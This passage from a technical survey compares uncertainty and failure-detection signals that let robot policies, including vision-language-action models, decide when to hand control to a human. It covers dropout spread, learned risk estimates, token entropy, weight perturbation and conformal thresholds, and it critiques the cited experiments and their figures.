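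Hung and colleagues found a flaw in raw spread that could affect many robots. An arm slows down as it approaches an object, so the proposed movements get shorter and the differences between them shrink. Two 10-millimeter movements that differ in direction by 30 degrees end about 5 millimeters apart, while two 1-millimeter movements with the same difference in direction end about 0.5 millimeters apart. Raw spread can therefore be lowest just before contact, when precision matters most.

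To correct for this, they replaced each proposed movement u with four numbers that describe its length and direction separately:

(λ‖u‖, (1 − λ)u/‖u‖)

Here λ sets the weight of length relative to direction. The uncertainty score is the total variance of these numbers over the 50 runs.

They then ran 800 test episodes, summed the uncertainty scores over a sliding window of 0.8 seconds, and recorded the highest sum in each episode. When they sorted the episodes into ten groups by this value, the success rate fell as the uncertainty rose. Among results that use dropout on a manipulation task, this one supports the fourth premise most directly.

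However, part of the trend between uncertainty and failure may come from how they measured it. An episode ended as soon as the robot succeeded, while a failed one continued to the step limit, so uncertainty had more chances to reach a high value in failed episodes. The highest value may also have occurred after the failure, when a handover would be too late. Comparing episodes at the same early time step would avoid both problems.

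When the uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the arm moved back to a recent position where it had been lower. A second network then predicted which actions would keep it low. To choose the threshold, Hung and colleagues assumed that episodes would succeed at the average rate r after a recovery. If n episodes exceed the threshold and k of them would have succeeded anyway, the expected gain is

nr − k

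With n = 40, r = 0.7 and k = 15, recovery should add 13 successes. A designer could use the same formula to set a threshold for human help, with r as the human's success rate, but would also have to subtract a penalty for each call.

In the placing task, recovery increased the success rate from 69 to 82 percent. Making a random movement at the same moments increased it to 74 percent, and returning to a random starting position increased it to 76 percent. The paper's headline gain of 22 percentage points compares the full method with the ordinary network, so 9 of those points came from changes to the network rather than from recovery. The experiment didn't test recovery started at random times, so it doesn't show how much of the other 13 points depends on using dropout to time the recovery.

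### Estimating failure directly

A designer who wants to predict failure can train a network to do that instead of inferring it from the spread of predicted actions. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two separate signals. Novelty is the variance among the actions of five policies trained on different random resamples of the data. Risk is an estimate of how likely the policy is to fail from the current state, however familiar that state is.

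Hoque and colleagues added the risk estimate to cover states that are familiar but dangerous, which they call bottlenecks. One example is a robot moving a spoon close to a person's mouth.

To estimate risk, they trained a network Q(s, a) to predict the chance of completing the task after action a in state s. The training target is 1 if the task is complete in state s. Otherwise it is γ times the network's own estimate for the next state, with γ set to 0.9999. Information about success thus spreads backward from the goal to earlier states, and a state 100 steps from certain success has a value of about 0.99. The risk is 1 − Q(s, a), and the robot calls a human if either the novelty or the risk exceeds its threshold. In the main experiments, they set each threshold so that 1 percent of previously visited states exceeded it.

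In tests of the method, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The table compares the full method with versions that used only one of the signals.

| Signal | Success without help | Success with help | Requests in the 20 runs with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 30 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 12 |
| Both | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 27 |

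The full method did best. The policies trained with only novelty or only risk each succeeded about half the time without human help. Surprisingly, help raised the success rate to 90 percent with novelty but only to 60 percent with risk, so ensemble disagreement detected many failures that the learned risk estimate missed. Part of the reason may be that novelty led to more than twice as many requests for help. Each signal also guided the training of its own policy, so the policies may have failed in different ways. A cleaner test would apply all three rules to the same finished policy with the same number of requests.

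The full method also did well on a real da Vinci robot routing a cable around four pegs. The policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials without help and in all 15 with help. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and requested help 7.9 times, compared with 3.0 tasks and 22.1 requests with SafeDAgger. The study did not include a rule based on ensemble disagreement alone, so it doesn't show how much the risk estimate contributed.

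The practical disadvantage of a risk estimate is that the network must learn which states lead to failure. Hoque and colleagues collect this information by regularly letting the unfinished policy run without help, which is acceptable when the robot is handling a ring and a cylinder but not when it is treating a patient. Measuring spread requires no examples of failure, although the designer may still want some to set the threshold.

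In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues tested four confidence measures in a much simpler setting. A simulated four-legged robot had to find a ball in a maze and avoid a trap. The maze had 60 squares and the robot could face eight directions, which gave only 480 states, so the software could store a separate value for each action in each state. The robot learned these values by trial and error, and the researchers stopped the training early so that some of its choices were still wrong. An action counted as correct if the robot then reached the ball within 30 actions, which makes this a test of task outcome.

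The four measures were:

- the number of training episodes in which the robot had visited the state
- the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions
- a version of this gap that also used the variability of the values
- the distance between the current value and a high estimate based on its 20 most recent values, which is large when the value is still changing

For each measure, the robot called a human in the 15 percent of states with the lowest confidence. With the measure based on recent values, the robot called a human for 82.7 percent of the wrong actions, compared with 67.3 percent for the simple gap and 28.9 percent for the version with variability.

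The number of visits to a state did worst overall, which bears on the fourth premise. In this maze, it measures exactly how much experience the robot has of a state, which dropout and ensembles can only estimate. But the robot most often visited states near the starting position, whether or not it had learned the right action there. So even a perfect measure of familiarity can predict failure poorly.

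The simple gap is the closest of the four to a softmax score because both compare the available actions without repeated runs. Both also cause false alarms at a fork.

Even the best measure would cause many false alarms. About 92 percent of the learned actions were correct, and 90.9 percent of these led to no call. In 1,000 equally likely states, the robot would call a human for about 68 wrong actions and 84 correct ones, so more than half the calls would be unnecessary. Crockett and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94.4 percent, but they calculated it for recognizing correct actions, which is easier because most actions are correct. The same figures give an F1 score of about 58 percent for recognizing wrong actions, which is what the robot must do when it decides whether to call.

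People still preferred these requests for help to constant supervision. In a study with seven participants, the robot found an average of 24.0 balls in two minutes when it requested help, and 19.3 when the human had to decide when to step in. All seven said deciding for themselves took more mental effort.

Another approach is to monitor what happens after the robot acts. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* that signals based only on actions can miss failures in which the instrument doesn't move as commanded. They trained a network on successful demonstrations to model what the camera should show a few steps later, given recent images and the robot's commands. The software raises an alarm when the actual image is too unlikely. Using a wrist camera, it detected 95.6 percent of failures across four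 tasks and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs.

This detection rate was higher than that of every other method tested, including those based on the policy's actions. However, the researchers staged 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or freezing the camera image. Such failures are especially hard to detect from the policy's uncertainty because they don't begin with a poor choice of action. On average, the alarms came about one second after the failure began. That may be soon enough for a person to pick up a dropped needle, but to stop the robot from tearing tissue, the person would need a warning before it moves.

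## Confidence signals in vision-language-action models

Most policies in the experiments so far learned a single task, with a network small enough to run many times per image. A VLA model follows written instructions for many tasks and can have billions of parameters. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in VLA models, reports success rates of 80 to 90 percent on tasks from the models' training data and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. A warning signal is therefore very important for these models, but running them repeatedly takes more computation than running a smaller network.

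### Action tokens and action samples

Some VLA models choose actions much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA divides each movement into seven dimensions: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each dimension, the network calculates a softmax output for every interval in the range of possible values, and the robot uses the most probable interval. In other models, a token doesn't correspond to any one dimension. The version of UniVLA that Zollo and Zemel tested picks four tokens from a codebook of 16, and a decoder turns the four together into a movement. π₀-FAST outputs tokens that represent a whole sequence of movements as frequencies.

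Other VLA models, such as π₀, generate actions by flow matching. The network starts with random numbers x and moves them in small steps toward a plausible action. At each step it predicts a velocity v from the current numbers, the progress s from 0 to 1, and the observation o:

x(s + δ) = x(s) + δ · v(x(s), s, o)

The result at s = 1 is an action chunk, a plan for the next several movements. Diffusion policies are similar but remove noise step by step. A different random start can give a different chunk, so at an obstacle some starts may lead left and others right. The network does not choose from a list of options, so it has no softmax output. In principle one can calculate the probability density of a chunk, but according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), this takes too much computation to be practical for actions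 with many dimensions. The usual substitute is to draw several chunks and measure how much they vary.

### From one token to a whole task

A handover rule needs one number, but a token-based model outputs several probabilities at every step. *SAFE* combines them into an uncertainty score in four ways: the average or maximum of −log pᵢ, and the average or maximum of Hᵢ. Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th chosen token, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the softmax output it came from.

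The confidence score depends on the rule used to combine token probabilities. If six tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and a seventh has 0.30, their average is 0.86, their minimum is 0.30 and their product is 0.22. Zollo and Zemel compared four rules on four models, and a different rule gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for each model: the arithmetic mean for NORA, the geometric mean for OpenVLA, the maximum for UniVLA and the minimum for MolmoAct. For NORA, the ECE was 0.442 with the minimum and 0.140 with the arithmetic mean.

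Combining the confidence of individual steps into one estimate for the whole task is harder. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE* last 200 to 500 steps. If a robot had a 99 percent chance of getting each of 300 steps right, and any mistake ruined the task, it would succeed 5 percent of the time. If it could correct every mistake, it would always succeed. The average token probability could be 0.99 in both cases. Many uncertain choices also have no effect on the outcome. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm moves. A policy trained on these demonstrations should have low confidence in its gripper actions, even though they don't put the task at risk.

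Run length can also distort the tests, and may have distorted those of Hung and colleagues. In LIBERO, a widely used simulation of household manipulation tasks, only failed runs continue to the time limit, so a score that just counted steps would identify them perfectly. *SAFE* corrects for this by cutting every LIBERO run to the length of the shortest run of the same task.

### Entropy close to guessing

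With that correction, token scores predicted failure poorly. *SAFE* tested them on LIBERO's ten longest tasks, with 50 runs each, and on a real Franka robot arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs, the first on tasks used to train or tune the detectors and the second on held-out tasks.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π₀-FAST, LIBERO | π₀-FAST, real arm |
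| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average entropy | 0.4527 / 0.5003 | 0.5093 / 0.5863 | 0.5067 / 0.4608 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.5294 / 0.5309 | 0.4669 / 0.6296 | 0.5923 / 0.5350 |
| Average −log p | 0.4405 / 0.5158 | 0.5246 / 0.5804 | 0.5160 / 0.4730 |
| Maximum −log p | 0.5025 / 0.5383 | 0.6132 / 0.6944 | 0.5374 / 0.4859 |
| Variance of 10 action samples | 0.6276 / 0.6543 | 0.7695 / 0.7450 | Not tested |
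| SAFE detector | 0.7268 / 0.7347 | 0.9006 / 0.8044 | 0.8676 / 0.6416 |

Several of the entropy values are within 0.03 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The best token score, 0.6944, is an average over three random splits of the tasks with a standard deviation of 0.14, so it is weak evidence that the maximum of −log p works well for π₀-FAST.

The variance of sampled actions did better. On π₀, which has no token probabilities, it reached 0.7518 on held-out tasks, slightly more than the SAFE detector's 0.7327. The states where π₀ samples several different movements may also be the harder ones, which would explain why variance did well even if it mainly measures ambiguity. Drawing ten samples made π₀ about 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST about 2.2 times slower, so *SAFE* left this method out of the real-robot test.

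The SAFE detector is a small network that takes the VLA model's last-layer features as input. At each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the running sum of these numbers is the failure score. The detector is trained with only one label per run, success or failure, to output higher numbers in failed runs and lower numbers in successful ones. Training takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond per decision.

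In one LIBERO test with π₀-FAST, the detector flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector must have responded to the task or the starting scene. Such an early warning is useful if a person can take over before the robot starts, but it is different from detecting a problem during the task, such as a slipping cup. Failures were also harder to detect on the real arm than in simulation, and no method scored above 0.65 on the real arm's held-out tasks.

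### Calibration before and during a task

Zollo and Zemel viewed token probabilities more favorably, partly because they measured calibration instead of ranking. They tested 22 combinations of model and LIBERO task suite, with 500 runs each, and mostly used the average token probability before the first movement. The table shows their results for OpenVLA. The last column gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the suite's success rate p, which is p(1 − p).

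| Task suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| Spatial | 0.828 | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Goal | 0.758 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

The constant has a lower Brier score in every row, even where the ECE is only 0.060, and in all 22 combinations. The comparison favors the constant, since an engineer would need to know the success rate in advance to set it. It also doesn't rule out some useful ranking, because the Brier score penalizes poor calibration too. But it shows that low calibration error before the first movement is little evidence that the confidence distinguishes good runs from bad ones. LIBERO-10 is also the suite on which *SAFE* found OpenVLA's token scores close to guessing, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions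 suggest.

Token confidence was more informative in the middle of a run. In six tests with OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through the run, and the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was usually largest around that point. The gap closed again near the end. If the robot has already knocked over a bottle, its chance of success is close to zero, but the policy may still give its next movement a high probability.

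A robot can't use this finding directly because a run's length isn't known until it ends. Failed runs also continue to the time limit, so their midpoint comes after more steps than that of a successful run. Some of the mid-run gap may therefore come from failures that had already happened by the midpoint.

Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to improve calibration. One was to rephrase the instruction 20 times, for example by replacing "pick up" with "grasp", and average the resulting confidences. The robot still acted on the original wording. Averaging cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial suite and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal, but did not improve MolmoAct's calibration. Like dropout, this method runs one network repeatedly with small changes, but it changes the input instead of the network. It requires no labeled outcomes.

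The other method fits a separate Platt curve for each dimension of the movement, because the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. In some cases this reduced the error by almost 20 percent compared with a single curve. The method requires runs with known outcomes, and Zollo and Zemel used 100 per suite.

### Learning from the outcomes of runs

A single Platt curve can't improve ranking, but a network that receives every token probability at every step might. It could learn to ignore the gripper token while the gripper is empty and weight it heavily during a grasp.

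Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained such networks on runs labeled as successes or failures. Their method borrows temporal-difference learning from reinforcement learning. Let f(hₜ) be the predicted chance of success after step t, given the history h up to then, and let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The loss for a run of T steps is

Σₜ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where the sum runs over all steps but the last. If the network predicts 0.6 at one step and 0.8 at the next, training moves the first prediction toward 0.8. Only the last prediction moves directly toward the outcome. They prove that the best predictor under a Brier score extended to whole runs is the policy's value function, which for a task with a yes-or-no outcome is the chance of success from the current point. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate learns in a similar way.

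The table gives AUROC on held-out tasks, averaged over 21 task splits. "Direct training" compares every prediction with the final outcome. The last column gives the best result among five detectors that use internal features. WidowX is a real robot arm. This UniVLA is a different model from the one in Zollo and Zemel's study.

| Model and setting | Average entropy | Probabilities, direct training | Probabilities, temporal difference | Best with internal features |
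| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.4675 | 0.7228 | 0.7272 | 0.6953 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.4936 | 0.6709 | 0.7297 | 0.8318 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.4736 | 0.5437 | 0.7017 | 0.6974 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.4630 | 0.8253 | 0.8339 | 0.8588 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka | 0.4907 | 0.5326 | 0.5737 | 0.6843 |

The softmax outputs contained information about failure that their average entropy did not capture. In OpenVLA's LIBERO runs, nearly all the improvement came from using outcome labels. For UniVLA, the temporal-difference loss was essential. On both real robot arms, internal features were clearly better.

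This result partly restores the case for using softmax outputs, but not necessarily for using softmax confidence. For π₀-FAST and UniVLA, the predictor receives logits over the decoder's vocabulary. These logits indicate both which movement the policy is selecting and its confidence in that movement, so the predictor may have learned that certain movements tend to precede failure.

This kind of predictor also estimates progress, since its value should rise as the task nears completion. The temporal-difference loss raised one detector's AUROC on held-out tasks from 0.6503 to 0.8294 when applied to π₀'s internal features, but lowered it from 0.6904 to 0.6512 for OpenVLA on LIBERO.

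The predictors did not transfer between settings. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the predictor trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.5369, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. An engineer would therefore have to collect new examples of success and failure for a new robot.

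### Dropout in a model trained without it

Many VLA models are trained without dropout. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) says this limits the direct use of MC dropout. An engineer can still switch off random units, but the network has not learned to keep its outputs consistent on familiar inputs when units are missing. Its outputs may therefore vary widely even on a familiar scene, and the spread may mostly reflect the effect of the missing units rather than the model's uncertainty.

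One could fine-tune the model with dropout before using it, but this gives up the advantage of a score that needs no retraining. Lee and Har instead make small random changes to the trained weights. For a weight matrix W with n inputs, each altered copy is

W + (σ/√n) · A · Bᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices of random Gaussian numbers and σ sets the strength of the change. Using two narrow matrices saves memory compared with a separate random number for every weight. The method works as follows:

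1. Before a run, the software creates four altered versions of the model and keeps them fixed until the run ends.
2. At each decision, the original and the four altered versions propose action chunks from the same observation. If the model uses flow matching, all five also start from the same noise.
3. The software calculates the variance among the five proposals and averages it over the steps and dimensions of the chunk.
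4. The average of the five most recent values is the failure score. The robot always carries out the original model's actions.

Because the starting noise is the same, the variance comes only from the altered weights. The method also works for models that output a single action and provide neither token probabilities nor samples. But the altered weights don't come from a Bayesian posterior. As with a fixed drop rate, the engineer determines how much the network varies, and more training data would not automatically reduce that variation.

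Lee and Har tested the method on π₀.₅, a flow-matching model, in 12 test suites of 500 runs each. The suites were versions of LIBERO with moved objects, new surroundings or changed object appearance. They also fine-tuned π₀.₅ to put a green cup in a box on a real arm. When they tested it with a black cup, it succeeded in 30 runs and failed in 20. The table shows the AUROC.

| Score | Simulation, average of 12 suites | Real arm, black cup |
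| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Entropy of sampled gripper positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.862 |

Random network distillation trains one network to match the outputs of a second, randomly initialized network, using features from successful runs. It treats a large matching error as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

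Weight perturbation beat the variance of sampled actions in all 12 suites, which is the clearest evidence here that varying the model adds something beyond varying the noise. Its lead over the entropy of sampled positions is less secure, because entropy did better in 6 of the 12 suites, and without the suite where entropy did worst, the averages would be 0.886 and 0.880. The AUROCs may also be too high for every method, because Lee and Har take the highest score in each run and don't describe correcting for failed runs lasting longer.

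The method is described as training-free, but in practice it needs failure data, because σ was chosen by how well it separated successes from failures. The best value was 0.6 for π₀.₅ in simulation and 0.05 for a version of OpenVLA. On the real arm, σ was set to 0.1 using 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup. At 0.3, the AUROC on those runs was only 0.400, so keeping the simulation value would have been risky.

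### Disagreement between flow-matching models

Römer and colleagues developed an ensemble method for flow matching in the same month. They use several models trained on the same data and compare the velocities the models predict on the way from noise to action. If two models' exact velocity fields are v₁ and v₂, the KL divergence between their action distributions is

∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖v₁(x, s, o) − v₂(x, s, o)‖² ds

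where E averages over the points x along the first model's paths. The weight s/(1 − s) is about 0.1 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the action is nearly finished. Averaging this quantity over all pairs of models gives the velocity-field disagreement.

Like mutual information, this score can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, which sample variance can't. If half of each ensemble model's samples go left of an obstacle and half go right, the samples vary widely, but the velocity fields agree, so the score is zero.

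Römer and colleagues report that velocity-field disagreement detected failures with 8 percentage points higher accuracy than existing methods. They also used it to decide which demonstrations to collect, which raised the average success rate on three real tasks from 39 to 47 percent with the same number of demonstrations. The drawback is having to fine-tune and store several large models.

Later work tries to avoid that extra computation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds small networks that estimate epistemic uncertainty from the internal features of one trained model. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) estimates uncertainty from the shape of a single model's velocity field. The field is nearly a linear function plus a constant when the next action is unambiguous. It loses this shape when several actions are plausible and also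 when the scene is unfamiliar, so a handover rule would still have to distinguish these cases.

Diff-DAgger (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2025) uses another confidence signal, the denoising error of a diffusion policy, to decide when a human expert should step in during training. It adds noise to the policy's proposed action and measures how well the network removes it. The network was trained to do this for demonstrated actions in familiar states, so a large error suggests that the state or the action is unfamiliar. This method needs only one trained model, but it has to run the network for many noise samples and noise levels.

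### Distance to the training data

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared this denoising error with cheaper signals. Their own detector combines two scores. The first measures how far the last-layer features f are from the features of the fine-tuning data:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the feature vectors in the fine-tuning data and Σ is their covariance matrix. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. The software calculates it separately for each action in the chunk and takes the maximum. It always uses the same starting noise, because otherwise the features would change even when the scene did not.

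The second score measures whether the robot keeps to its plans. Suppose a policy plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again. The last five movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first five of the new one. The score is the average difference between these two sets of movements, divided by the range of the planned positions, so a mismatch raises the score more during slow, precise work. One change of plan can be harmless, so the software smooths the score over time. The robot raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

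Seligmann and colleagues tested two flow-matching models, X-VLA and π₀.₅, on six real tasks and on simulated LIBERO tasks with various disturbances. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the simulated tasks. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures detected. Unlike the AUROC, this measure depends on how common failures are, so values can be compared only within a column.

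| Score | X-VLA | π₀.₅ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Denoising error | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Mismatch between sampled plans | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mismatch between successive plans | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Distance to training features | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| VLA-FAIL, both of its scores | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The mismatch between sampled plans was the best signal for X-VLA and the worst for π₀.₅, which is a strong reason not to choose a signal based on tests on another model. VLA-FAIL was more consistent, but combining its two scores sometimes lowered performance. With π₀.₅ in a real kitchen setup, the mismatch between successive plans scored 0.99 alone, while the combination scored 0.74. VLA-FAIL's main advantage is speed. It added 1 to 2 percent to the time per decision, while the methods in the top three rows need 32 samples each and could not run in real time.

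Distance to the training data shares the weakness of other familiarity measures. In Lee and Har's simulation, when objects changed appearance, random network distillation had an AUROC of 0.968 in the Spatial tasks but 0.542 in the LIBERO-10 tasks. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both its features and its plans may look normal.

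### Examples of failure and the missing dropout test

The signals differ in how much the robot must compute and in whether an engineer needs failed runs to build them.

| Signal | Extra computation | Needs failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability or entropy | Almost none | No |
| Rephrased instructions | One run per wording | No |
| Variance of sampled actions | Several samples | No |
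| SAFE detector | Almost none | Yes |
| Temporal-difference calibration | A small network | Yes |
| Weight perturbation | Four altered models | To choose the strength |
| Velocity-field disagreement | Several trained models | No |
| VLA-FAIL | One extra pass or less | No |

A handover rule also needs a threshold. Several of these studies set it from successful runs alone, using conformal prediction.

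Labeled failures often helped, especially when the detector had access to internal features. But the real-arm experiment in *SAFE* involved 390 failed runs, and failures collected in advance may not include the kind that occurs after the robot moves to a new place.

None of the comparisons by *SAFE*, Zollo and Zemel, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, Lee and Har, or Seligmann and colleagues includes MC dropout. The success of weight perturbation suggests that varying one trained model can reveal likely failures, but it doesn't show that dropout's random masks would work as well. A direct test would fine-tune a token-based model with dropout and compare its softmax outputs with the spread of its predictions under dropout on the same runs. It should also include a predictor trained on the token probabilities, since average entropy alone would be too weak a baseline.

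## Choosing when to call the human

The fifth premise is that a threshold on the confidence score can make handovers safe without raising more alarms than people can tolerate. The right threshold depends on how harmful a failure would be, how disruptive a call is, and what the human can do once called.

### A rule based on costs

Let p be the probability that the policy fails if it continues, F the cost of a failure and C the cost of a call. If the human always succeeds, continuing costs pF on average and calling costs C. The robot should therefore call when

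pF > C, or p > C/F

If a failure is as bad as losing 50 minutes of an operator's time and a call takes 2 minutes, the robot should call whenever the chance of failure exceeds 4 percent. The score then needs to be calibrated around 4 percent, which is hard to check because 100 runs at that level contain only about four failures.

The human may also fail. If h is the chance that the task fails despite the call, calling costs C + hF, and the rule becomes

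p − h > C/F

With h at 10 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 4 to 14 percent. The value of h also depends on when the robot calls. When a cup is already falling, p is close to 1, but so is h, and a call achieves nothing. The best time to call is when a human would make the most difference, which may be well before failure is most likely.

A call can also do harm elsewhere if the operator is responsible for several robots. If a call has a 3 percent chance of causing an equally serious failure elsewhere, the threshold rises again, to 17 percent. Thompson and colleagues include this risk in the objective for their surgical robot, but only for unnecessary calls, even though a necessary call also takes the surgeon away from other patients.

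Early calls are more valuable because people need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car that asked them to resume control in non-emergencies. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and reading beforehand made them slower. At 5 meters per second, the speed of the rally car in Lee and colleagues' experiments, a vehicle travels between about 10 and 130 meters in that time. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies, found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent or they have practiced a takeover, and more slowly when they are holding a device. A robot that can stop and wait safely avoids most of this problem, but a moving car or a robot holding tissue under tension may not be able to stop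 safely.

### Rare failures and frequent alarms

Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 runs. A detector catches 90 percent of failures and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of successful runs. It makes 9 useful calls and 99 needless ones, so only one call in 12 is useful. If the policy failed more often, a much larger share of the same detector's calls would be useful.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Useful calls | Needless calls | Share of calls that are useful |
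| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The AUROC would be the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. Improving the policy makes failures rarer, so a larger share of the alarms are false, even if the detector is as good as before.

Calling the human can be worthwhile even when most calls are needless. Using the figures above and assuming the human always succeeds, the 108 calls in the top row take 216 minutes and prevent 450 minutes' worth of failures. But if the human fails in 10 percent of the runs they take over, they ruin about 10 runs that the robot would have completed and rescue about 8 that it would have failed. Total failures rise from 10 to about 12, so the handover rule makes the system less safe.

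The false-alarm rate in this example is per run. If a robot checked its score 100 times per run and the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check would cause at least one false alarm in about 10 percent of runs.

Frequent false alarms also change how people respond. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), participants worked on another task while hearing alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. An operator who did the same when one alarm in 12 was genuine, and could not tell which, would respond to fewer than one of the nine useful calls. The experiment did not test a rate that low, and an operator who knew that a patient was at risk might respond more often.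 Still, a detection rate measured without a human in the loop is an upper limit on the share of failures the handover rule will prevent.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold with a known average error rate, even if the softmax outputs are badly calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for a network that chooses among options:

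1. Collect n cases that were not in the training data, and label the correct option in each.
2. For each case, calculate the score s = 1 − (softmax output of the correct option). A high score means the network gave the correct option little probability.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position

   k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

   where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this score q.
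4. For a new case, keep every option with a softmax output of at least 1 − q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.72, the set contains every option with a softmax output of at least 0.28. Outputs of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 give a set of two options, and outputs of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 give a set of one.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to land in any position when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option.

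Angelopoulos and Bates point out that conformal prediction's guarantee holds even if the network's scores are random noise, but the prediction sets are then random too, and large enough to contain the right answer by chance. The error rate is therefore fixed however well the scores rank the possible answers, but a poor ranking makes the robot call the human more often.

The guaranteed rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for one particular set can be higher or lower. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90 percent, the rate for a single set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the number Angelopoulos and Bates suggest for most purposes, the standard deviation falls to about 1 percentage point.

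The rate also averages over situations. Suppose 90 percent of the cups a robot handles are dry and 10 percent are wet. A method that always includes the right grasp for dry cups and never for wet ones meets a 90 percent target exactly. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, in general, no method can guarantee the rate for every input. An engineer can calibrate separately for each group, but only if the robot can recognize the group and there are enough examples of it.

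The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the key assumption. Exchangeability means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability distribution. OOD states break this assumption. If every calibration cup was dry and the robot now meets wet ones, the wet cups' scores may be higher than most of the 99 calibration scores. More than 10 percent of the sets will then miss the right option, and the calibration data can't show how many more.

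Failure detectors apply the same idea to successful runs. The engineer records the highest failure score in each of n successful runs and sets the threshold at the score in position k. With α = 0.1, on average at most 10 percent of new successful runs will trigger an alarm, which would allow the 99 needless calls in the example above. The calculation uses no failed runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. *SAFE* also limits only false alarms, but its threshold varies over time.

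### Softmax outputs over plans

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), is the best-known robot that uses a conformal set to decide when to call a human. A language model receives an instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here", then prompts the model to pick the right option and reads the softmax output for each letter. This multiple-choice format avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

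If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the options to a human, who picks one. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences because the steps in a sequence depend on one another. The score for a sequence comes from the step where the correct option had the lowest softmax output. They calibrated on 400 examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks.

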